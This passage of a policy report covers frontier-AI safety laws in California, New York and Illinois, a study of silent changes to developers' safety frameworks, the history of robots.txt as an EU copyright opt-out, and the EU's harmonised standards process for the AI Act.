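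Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model shows what the deleted ban would have covered. In April 2026 the company judged the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release and gave it only to vetted organisations. This was consistent with the Seoul pledge, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to restrict the model, and that another company might have released it. In June the federal government did restrict access to Mythos, but it used export controls, which limit who may receive a technology and don't require developers to make a model safe before release.

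### The audit that Illinois kept

Requirements for outside evaluation were limited, dropped or strongly opposed everywhere. The EU code requires it, but exempts a company if its model is similar to one already known to be safe or if no suitable evaluator is available. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of New York's audit clause to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Illinois also faced strong lobbying, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the opponents, which may help explain why its clause survived.

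From 2028 a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor needs expertise in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflict. The developer must post a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days. The version of the bill that passed its first chamber, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes the audits in more detail. The developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, but the company could require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The report would describe every material deviation from the law's requirements and the reason for it.

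This answers the complaint that nobody checks, but the auditor measures the company against its own promises. Suppose a framework commits the company to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips one test. The auditor should catch that. But if the company had changed "will test" to "may test" before the audit, the auditor would find nothing wrong. Zhu similarly argues that an auditor who has only the current text treats it as the baseline, including any earlier changes.

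CSIS warns that Illinois can also penalise the auditors, and that many people with the right skills are independent researchers who may not want the risk.

### How companies revise their promises

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much of this rewriting a reader can see. The study collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven companies had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu coded 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting any sentence in which a company bound itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". Zhu classed a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what consequence followed.

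For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Companies had published accounts for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Under the strict measure, 252 of these changes (64%) were silent, meaning that the company either didn't mention them or named only the general area, for instance by noting that it had adjusted how often it reviews the framework. Under the lenient measure, which accepts a mention of the area, 118 (30%) were silent.

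The remaining four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision.

Some of the changes are easy to miss. Google DeepMind's framework once defined a threshold for AI-driven research partly as AI progress at around twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. The next version gave only "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access but kept a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog. Meta was more open about a bigger change, listing that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

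Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments. Counting these lowers the share to a little under half of all material changes, but a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to pause.

Weakenings were also more often silent than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% under the strict measure and 33% against 30% under the lenient one. Companies pointed to the general area of a change about equally often in both cases, but they were more likely to spell out strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

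### How far to trust the numbers

AI models did most of the coding. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass, repeated it three times and later recoded the disputed cases, so a tool made by one of the companies under study was used to help judge that company's own policy. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently.

The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but much less on whether a company had announced it. Two further Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. On the same sample, the strict rate was 52% and 55% using the two models' codes, and 58% using Zhu's.

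The lenient rate is less reliable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. It seems safe to conclude that companies leave a large share of their changes unexplained and that most changes to existing promises loosen them, but the exact percentages are less certain.

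### A list of every change

California requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, and the EU code requires a changelog. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy either requirement with a line about a whole class of commitments, the kind of line that left a third of the changes only partly announced. The study proposes also requiring companies to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text.

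A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would meet this duty almost automatically. Anthropic already publishes redlines for many of its revisions. Zhu traced one revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left out two. But a redline marks a corrected comma and an abandoned promise the same way, so readers must still work out which edits matter. The proposal therefore also includes a requirement to state the direction of each change.

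The duty to justify changes has not visibly solved the problem. Silent changes made up 60% of the total in the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five completed after, but eight pairs are too few to show the law's effect either way. xAI's revision of June 2026 is more telling. Zhu counted 44 material changes in it and found no account of them, although SB 53 had required justifications for six months. Zhu does not accuse xAI of a breach, and the statute's test applies to the framework as a whole, but the attorney general would still have reason to ask about the missing justifications.

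### Anthropic's two documents

Some companies now keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In it, the company promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in almost the same words as the statute. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

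Anthropic then rewrote the voluntary policy. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to stop training until safeguards were ready. The company now commits to delay only if it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The new version also turned other measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were hard but achievable in the current environment, and that the industry as a whole had to deal with the remaining risks. Its argument is that one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on.

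Anthropic's long explanation made clear that the unilateral pause was gone, but other changes were easier to overlook. The company dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Its detailed plans for security audits remained only in the compliance framework, in vaguer terms, and the explanation did not connect the two versions. Zhu counted 86 material changes in this revision, of which 58 were silent under the strict measure and 27 under the lenient one.

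SB 53 requires a company to comply with its "frontier AI framework", and Anthropic evidently wrote the compliance document to be that framework. If so, breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would probably not breach that duty, though the statute's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might still apply.

Companies have a decent case for keeping two documents. A company that can be fined up to $1 million for missing a target has reason to set fewer targets, and a separate legal document lets it keep promising more than the law requires. But the law then applies only to the more cautious document. Anthropic's rewrite should not be blamed on the law, however. The company gave other reasons, and it had been softening its pause commitments since October 2024, when it replaced one of them with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

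Microsoft's framework is better evidence that a legal minimum can weaken a company's practice. Microsoft had committed to discussing improvements to the framework every six months. The February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months, and Microsoft described the change in its changelog as aligning with "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both call for a yearly review.

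### Whether a company should be able to rewrite its promise

Americans for Responsible Innovation regards this freedom as a basic flaw in SB 53. A company could comply by writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. To drop a commitment, it only has to publish a new version. The law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the company identifies one in a model already in use. The group wants a federal agency with the power to turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards.

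Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue for the lighter approach in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary. They describe SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices, and as a model for "evidence-generating transparency measures". On this view, legislators should first make companies show what they do, and can set standards later, once they have a record to learn from. Singer was a lead writer of the expert report behind the law, so he has a stake in its reputation. He and Phillips-Robins concede that the law's high bar for reporting incidents may leave governments with less to learn from.

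Under the law, a large developer can still rewrite its framework, but it can no longer withdraw it or refuse to publish one, as it could when the norm was voluntary. Tran (2025) makes a similar point in *Governing Frontier AI* about xAI, which had been criticized for opaque safety testing and now has to publish like its rivals.

The disclosure defence depends on what outsiders can do with the disclosures. Zhu's study would have been impossible if companies had kept their frameworks private, which counts in the law's favour. But it took a specialist, a codebook and several AI models to find changes that the companies had left out of their own explanations, and few legislators or journalists will go to that trouble. Anthropic also withdrew the three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so nobody outside the company can check its changelog against them. SB 53 requires a company to publish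 the new version but not to keep the old one online. If the law is meant to build up evidence, keeping old versions and listing changes would be easy ways to help.

Neither addition would satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation, because documenting a weak promise, however thoroughly, does not strengthen it. Only an outside standard would meet the group's objection, which California never adopted and New York gave up.

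### The bills before Congress

Federal legislators first followed the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would preempt state laws. According to CSIS, it used the same core measures as the state laws and added independent verification organisations, a model that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted.

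By early December three stronger proposals were pending. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

One of the three is Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

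These proposals would revive and strengthen a provision the states dropped, since a power to block a model goes further than New York's deleted ban. The states' experience suggests that such a power will be among the first provisions dropped in negotiations. But the political setting has changed since then, and Illinois has shown that a contested provision can survive. The version of the Illinois bill that passed its first chamber also let developers comply through a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law required independent audits at least roughly as strict.

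## How did robots.txt go from web custom to internet standard to copyright rule?

California's SB 53 holds AI developers to promises they wrote themselves, whereas website owners write the rules in robots.txt and hope that developers, who have signed no agreement, will follow them. Owners have used the file since 1994 to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. The EU now also expects AI developers to treat it as a way of refusing permission to train on copyrighted work, although it wasn't designed for that purpose.

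### What the file does

Robots.txt is a short text file at a fixed address on a website. A newspaper might publish this one:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler without its own entry, so most crawlers may fetch anything except the drafts. The second entry disallows the whole site for GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. GPTBot could still fetch the pages, because the newspaper's server sends them to anyone who requests them. To be sure of keeping it out, a publisher has to block the crawler's network addresses or put the pages behind a password.

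If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may fetch everything. Silence means yes.

### From a mailing list to a standard

Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). He and other people who wrote crawlers, then usually called robots, settled the text on a mailing list on 30 June 1994. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) lists incidents that prompted it, in which some robots overloaded servers with rapid requests and others reached pages where following a link could cast a vote. The same document describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody".

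Robots.txt needed little enforcement. Three days later, Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, told a web mailing list that most robots in operation already used the method or had promised to. Few people wrote robots then, and many of them were on the list. Search engines later had their own reason to follow it, since they wanted access to sites and sites wanted the visitors they sent.

The custom had no official text for 25 years, and developers interpreted it slightly differently. Google took it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body that writes technical standards for the internet, which published it as a standard in September 2022. Koster wrote the standard, *RFC 9309*, with three Google employees. *RFC 9309* settled questions the 1994 text had left open. If a server error keeps a crawler from getting the file, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If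 the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch anything. A crawler should not rely on a saved copy of the file that is more than 24 hours old.

But the standard added no enforcement, and the IETF does not penalize anyone who ignores it. The standard describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization".

### How the EU made a reservation out of it

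The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets people who have lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large amounts of material. Under Article 4(3), copyright holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights in an appropriate manner, such as "machine-readable means" for material online. They cannot opt out of a separate exception for research organisations.

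This default is closer to robots.txt than to copyright, which normally requires a copier to get permission first. The directive never mentions robots.txt, though, and its recitals give a website's terms and conditions as an example of a reservation, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from robots.txt. The wording is loose enough that a speaker quoted in *A Thousand Times No* (2025) asked what "expressly", "appropriate" and "machine-readable" meant, and who counted as a rightsholder. Project DisCo, a technology trade association's blog, defends the vagueness as a deliberate way to avoid tying the law to one protocol.

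Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Signatories to the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to using crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable, according to a July document published by the European Parliament (2026). They must also respect other suitable protocols that standards bodies adopt or that an EU process identifies. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the Act's requirement still applies to both.

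### What counts as machine-readable

German courts considered this question in a case about one photograph. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check whether it matched its caption. LAION was building a dataset of nearly six billion links to images with descriptions, which AI companies later used for training. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading in ordinary English, and Kneschke sued LAION.

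The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because LAION's copying came under the research exception. It added, without deciding the point, that a prohibition in plain language might well be machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand one. The higher court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 but disagreed about the plain-language prohibition. It held that LAION could also rely on the general exception, because nobody had shown that software in 2021 could automatically recognise and act on such a sentence. González Otero's *AI and copyright* describes this as a change from "machine-readable" to "machine-actionable". The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

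The practical lesson for site owners is to use a format that crawlers already process, most obviously robots.txt. But the ruling depends on what software could do in 2021. A court looking at copying done in 2026 could find that the same English sentence is enough, because the developer's own model can read it.

Even a robots.txt file may not be enough to opt out if it omits the relevant crawler. In 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected the publisher DPG Media's opt-out against a news-monitoring company because DPG's file excluded only certain AI bots, not the company's crawler.

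### American courts and the sign on the lawn

American copyright law has no opt-out for data mining, so plaintiffs have had to argue that other rules cover robots.txt. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had broken the law against circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025, reasoning that a robots.txt file, like a sign asking people to keep off the grass, does not control access.

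An older ruling offers limited support for the opposite view. In 2007 a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that a robots.txt file was an access control, because the Internet Archive had built its system to obey such files. The defendants still won, since the Archive's system had malfunctioned and they had not circumvented anything. In 2000 eBay obtained an injunction against Bidder's Edge, which kept crawling its auctions against its wishes, but the judge relied on the burden on eBay's servers, so the case helps little against a crawler that makes few requests.

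Leaving robots.txt empty does not give permission in the United States either. When the Associated Press sued the news-monitoring firm Meltwater, a New York court refused in 2013 to infer a licence from websites' failure to exclude the firm's crawler. Under US copyright law, a publisher therefore gives up nothing by staying silent and gains little by objecting, whereas in Europe both choices have legal effect.

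### What a crawling rule cannot express

Koster's file controls which pages crawlers may visit, but copyright holders care about how those pages are used afterwards. Suppose the newspaper wants to appear in search results but keep its articles out of AI training. If one crawler collects pages for both, the newspaper can only accept or refuse the visit. Some companies get around this by offering separate names for separate uses. Google-Extended, for instance, has no crawler of its own, but sites can put the name in robots.txt to keep their pages out of future Gemini models while staying in Google Search. The newspaper has to know each company's names, though, and a new crawler is covered only by the site's default rules until the newspaper hears about it.

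Google-Extended does not control the AI answers inside Google Search. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had imposed a binding requirement by June 2026, and that Google responded by testing a separate control for those answers in its tools for site owners.

The 1994 text acknowledged that only a server's administrator can maintain the file, not the people who write the pages. That was a small nuisance when the file was used to manage server load, but it matters much more when the file expresses a copyright reservation, because Article 4(3) gives that choice to the rightsholder. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a 2025 study, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists did not know the file existed or could not edit it where they hosted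 their work. A platform can also opt out photographers who would have been happy to be included.

The file also covers only one website. If a reader copies a newspaper article to a forum, the newspaper's file does not apply there, and a block added in 2026 does not affect a copy that an archive made in 2021. LAION found its images through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The European Commission has funded a study of a central registry of opt-outs. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the study found that technology able to recognise a work after someone shares, reformats or renames it could help. Such technology would attach the reservation to the work instead of the website.

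### Who blocks and who obeys

Publishers have changed their robots.txt files quickly. *Is Misinformation More Open?*, a 2025 study, found that the share of reputable news sites excluding at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share was about 9%. If AI companies comply, articles from reliable sites are more likely to be missing from training data. The marketing firm BuzzStream checked about 100 leading British and American news sites and reported in January 2026 that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages to answer users' questions.

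The evidence on whether bots obey robots.txt is patchier. TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring a robots.txt prohibition rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if publishers stop trusting the file, and its figures come only from its customers. Researchers at Duke University, who had less at stake, also found noncompliance in a 2025 study of 40 days of web logs. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. Neither count includes bots that successfully pass as a person's browser. In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search firm Perplexity of disguising its bots this way. Perplexity disputed this.

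Part of the trouble is that people disagree about what counts as a crawler. Perplexity and others argue that a program fetching one page because a user asked about it is acting for that user, much as a browser does, and need not check robots.txt. Publishers see such a visit as the loss of a reader who might have come to their site.

Still, most requests in TollBit's data complied. The *aipref update*, a technical account of the IETF's work on AI, explains why large companies might prefer to do so. A company known for ignoring robots.txt gives sites a reason to block everyone, which would anger its competitors. This is roughly the bargain of 1994, but it depends on sites being able to see who ignores their robots.txt.

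### The IETF tries to add purposes

The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025 to let site owners state how their content may be used, as well as whether crawlers may visit. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group planned to deliver two documents by August 2025, one defining the vocabulary and one explaining how to attach a preference to a page. Its call for final agreement failed. In slides for a later IETF meeting, the chairs admitted that they had underestimated the disagreements, and the group moved its deadline to August 2026.

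Search was one of the hard parts because search engines use AI models to rank pages, and a ban on all AI processing could push a site down the results or out of them. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants preferred a broad definition of AI training that covers using a work to produce or refine a model, partly because a developer could otherwise train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to generate text. They agreed much less about fetching pages to answer questions, which some small publishers now consider the bigger threat.

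The group also had to decide what effect a preference should have. It agreed to keep access and use separate, and discussed wording that limits the document's aim to making sure recipients understand a preference, without requiring them to comply. Libraries and universities worried that cautious lawyers would treat any "no" as binding even where the law allows copying. Noble (2026) objects to the work on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, because automated access also lets people find, preserve and analyse what is online.

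The August 2026 deadline passed too. On 30 October Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support a shared signal, which an Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, had submitted to the IETF that day. A site writes an ordinary robots.txt entry but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training by any company on everything except the press kit. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start honouring it on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic have not set dates. At Google the line will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, so it will restrict more at one company than at another. Days earlier, Google was still explaining that robots.txt covers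 crawling and not what happens to the content, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*.

Kelley's proposal has "no formal standing" at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that this may not matter if enough sites adopt it. Cooper also points out that the companies included no matching line for search, although Google and Microsoft run nearly the whole search market and the working group had provisionally agreed on a definition they could have used. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the signal a "voluntary effort". OpenAI published "Fair use benefits everyone" on the same day.

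A site owner who uses the new line will also find it harder to tell whether anyone obeys it. The owner can see in the server's logs when a crawler ignores an ordinary prohibition, but not when a company fetches a page legitimately for search and then trains on it.

### The Commission's list

The European Commission is meanwhile deciding which other opt-out methods providers must recognise. Several exist, including two designed specifically for Article 4(3), and Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes the landscape as fragmented. The Commission consulted from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026 and held a workshop on 2 June, described in *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. In late July it was still trying to get stakeholders to agree. It plans to publish a list and review it at least every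 two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

A list would help photographers if it included labels that travel inside an image file, which robots.txt cannot do. It would also give a court something firmer than the phrase "machine-readable." But the code calls for general agreement, including from both the companies that train models and the rightsholders who want to be paid.

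### Did it help to go through a standards body first?

Having a technical standard first helped with the old question of which crawlers may visit a site. By the time the EU needed a rule that crawlers could follow, the IETF had specified exactly how to read a robots.txt file, including what to do when a server fails, so the EU's code could refer to that text in a line. An official can test compliance by putting up a page, disallowing it in robots.txt and checking the server logs, which is far easier than deciding whether a company's safety framework is good enough. In the LAION case, where the restriction was written as an ordinary sentence, the parties were still arguing four years after the download over whether a computer could have understood it.

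The standard was much less help with AI training. It recorded a custom about server traffic, but the EU then relied on it to convey copyright holders' wishes, which neither Koster in 1994 nor the IETF in 2022 had intended it to do. An IETF working group has been trying to fill this gap for almost two years. It has struggled because how far publishers may control the use of their work is a political question that engineers have no mandate to settle.

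The delay also let the largest companies choose which part of the gap to fill. They offered a training signal, which restricts them least now that, as Cooper notes, the industry's attention has moved to fetching pages on demand. The code doesn't oblige its signatories to honour Kelley's draft, because the IETF has not adopted it. The Commission could change that by putting the draft on its list, and could require a search line as a condition.

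## How do standards bodies turn practice into rules for AI?

The IETF wrote its robots.txt standard for people who run crawlers and websites, and the EU later gave it a legal use. For high-risk AI systems, the law comes first. Legislators write a broad duty, such as managing risks, and the Commission then asks a standards body to work out what companies must do to meet it. The EU has made much of its product law this way since 1985. Supporters expect people who build and test products to describe good practice more accurately than legislators could, and to keep the description up to date. The first standard for the AI Act came out in July 2026, so these expectations can now be compared with one finished case.

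### From a request to a presumption

Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the two associations set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.

The process starts with a request from the Commission. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *M/593*, the first one for AI dates from 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The Commission issued a new version in 2025 to match the final text.

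JTC 21 then drafts the standards. Experts apply to join through their country's standards body and settle the wording by consensus. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials are registered as observers, and that they explain the law at meetings but don't vote or draft.

When a draft standard is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. The national members then normally hold a formal vote. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts of the delayed AI standards could skip this vote if they passed the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the change as exceptional and temporary. When a draft skips the vote, the committee deals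 with the comments in the next version, so companies may start using a standard before known objections to it have been answered.

The Commission reviews the finished text against a checklist, which says, among other things, that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and the tests should be reproducible. The Commission can't rewrite the technical content, but it can refuse to accept the standard. If it accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Article 40 of the AI Act gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity only after that reference is published.

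Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, and the Commission has cited a standard on risk management. If the company follows the standard, the authorities must presume that its risk management complies with the Act unless they can prove otherwise. The company can legally ignore the standard, but then it has to convince the authorities with its own evidence. Most companies will probably follow the standard, which would make a private committee's voluntary document the usual way of obeying the law.

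Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Article 41 also lets the Commission write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work, such as a standard that does too little to protect fundamental rights. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are less voluntary, because a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good. In February the Commission had no plans to write any.

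### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Practitioner norms can enter this process through an existing standard, such as one for quality management. A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, along with records of whether staff followed them. Manufacturers have long expected their suppliers to have such systems. ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main global standards organisations published in December 2023, applied the same approach to AI. An organisation sets its own AI policy and objectives, assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Outside auditors can certify the system, and Anthropic is among the companies that hold a certificate.

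Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled that standard unsuitable. It found fundamental differences between the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

ISO standards traditionally define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a company that sells software for sorting job applications, a risk in the ISO sense might be that customers dislike the software or that a rival launches first. Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations must also consider effects on individuals and society, but each one decides how much weight to give these against its commercial aims. Under the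 Act, the company, as the provider, must control the risk that the software wrongly rejects applicants, even if every customer is happy with it.

JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes it as home-grown and aimed at Article 17 of the AI Act. Older quality management practice still shaped it. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has one group of definitions for management systems and another for the AI Act. The finished standard covers governance, documentation and control of a system over its whole life, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). These are familiar parts of quality management.

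Companies were already learning to manage AI systematically, but mainly for their own purposes. The European version improved on this norm by directing the same routines at protecting other people. A company that adopted the norm early and has an ISO certificate probably has many of the right procedures, but the certificate doesn't bring the presumption of conformity, so the company may need a second audit of much the same paperwork.

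EN 18286 also keeps a weakness of its predecessor. Auditors can use it to check that a company has and follows a procedure for testing its software, but the procedure itself may be poor. The Commission's checklist seems designed to prevent this by calling for requirements on the product's design and properties, not on the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet that criterion, because Article 17 itself regulates how the company works. Checking whether the software is accurate or fair depends on the other standards, which are still unfinished.

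### How late standards moved the law

The Commission's first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the amount of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. No standard was ready by the deadline. EN 18286 reached public enquiry only that autumn, less than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

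The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final dates in case that took too long. This would have given private committees influence over when a law began to apply. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

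The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and exam scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to both late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, so the committee is only partly responsible. The regulation also extends simplified quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones.

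Some effects of the 16-month delay will be lasting. A provider that has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the new date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The recruitment company could therefore release its software in November 2027 and sell the same version to employers for years. The later the rules start, the more products will qualify for this exception.

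EN 18286, the quality management standard, is the only one of the main standards known to have gone through every stage. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The risk management standard was still a draft when it went out for enquiry in May, according to the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The logging standard, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, is a joint project with the global bodies. Smith reported that when EN 18286 entered its enquiry, the drafters of the logging standard had reached consensus but were still a few weeks from a ballot. In July, CEN and CENELEC still described risk management, cybersecurity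 and logging as areas that future standards would cover.

A company preparing for December 2027 can follow an official text on how to organise its procedures, but no such text covers most of what those procedures are supposed to achieve.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. In July it complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

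The two counts show majorities for opposite sides. The membership may have changed between them, but consultants could explain much of the difference, since one who advises AI companies could be "corporate" in the first count and "independent" in the second. Outsiders cannot check this because the committee's list gives the national body that appointed each expert, not the employer, and a code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission admitted that it held no official statistics.

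Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients, and wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that requiring this declaration would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with the technical knowledge that standards need. That is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but the Commission could still ask them to disclose who they work for.

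The raw numbers are also a poor guide to who writes the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this. In an average year ANEC receives €1.37 million and the trade unions €366,000 for their work on all standards, not just those on AI. The organisations still find it hard to keep up, because the work takes years and they also need people in the national bodies.

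Legislation can be unbalanced too, since the largest AI companies had a say in most of the bills and codes on safety frameworks. But California's committee analysis of SB 53 named the organisations for and against the bill, whereas nobody outside JTC 21 can find out who backed a particular sentence in EN 18286.

### Who may read the text

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. The case concerned an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, whose supplier had delivered stone that swelled and damaged a building. The parties disagreed about whether the stone met a European standard, and the Court decided that it could interpret that standard. It also held that the Commission must closely monitor how standards bodies write these standards.

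In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of standards, including several on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell them. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission, reasoning that people must be able to find out what harmonised standards require because those standards have legal effects, and that this public interest outweighs the commercial one.

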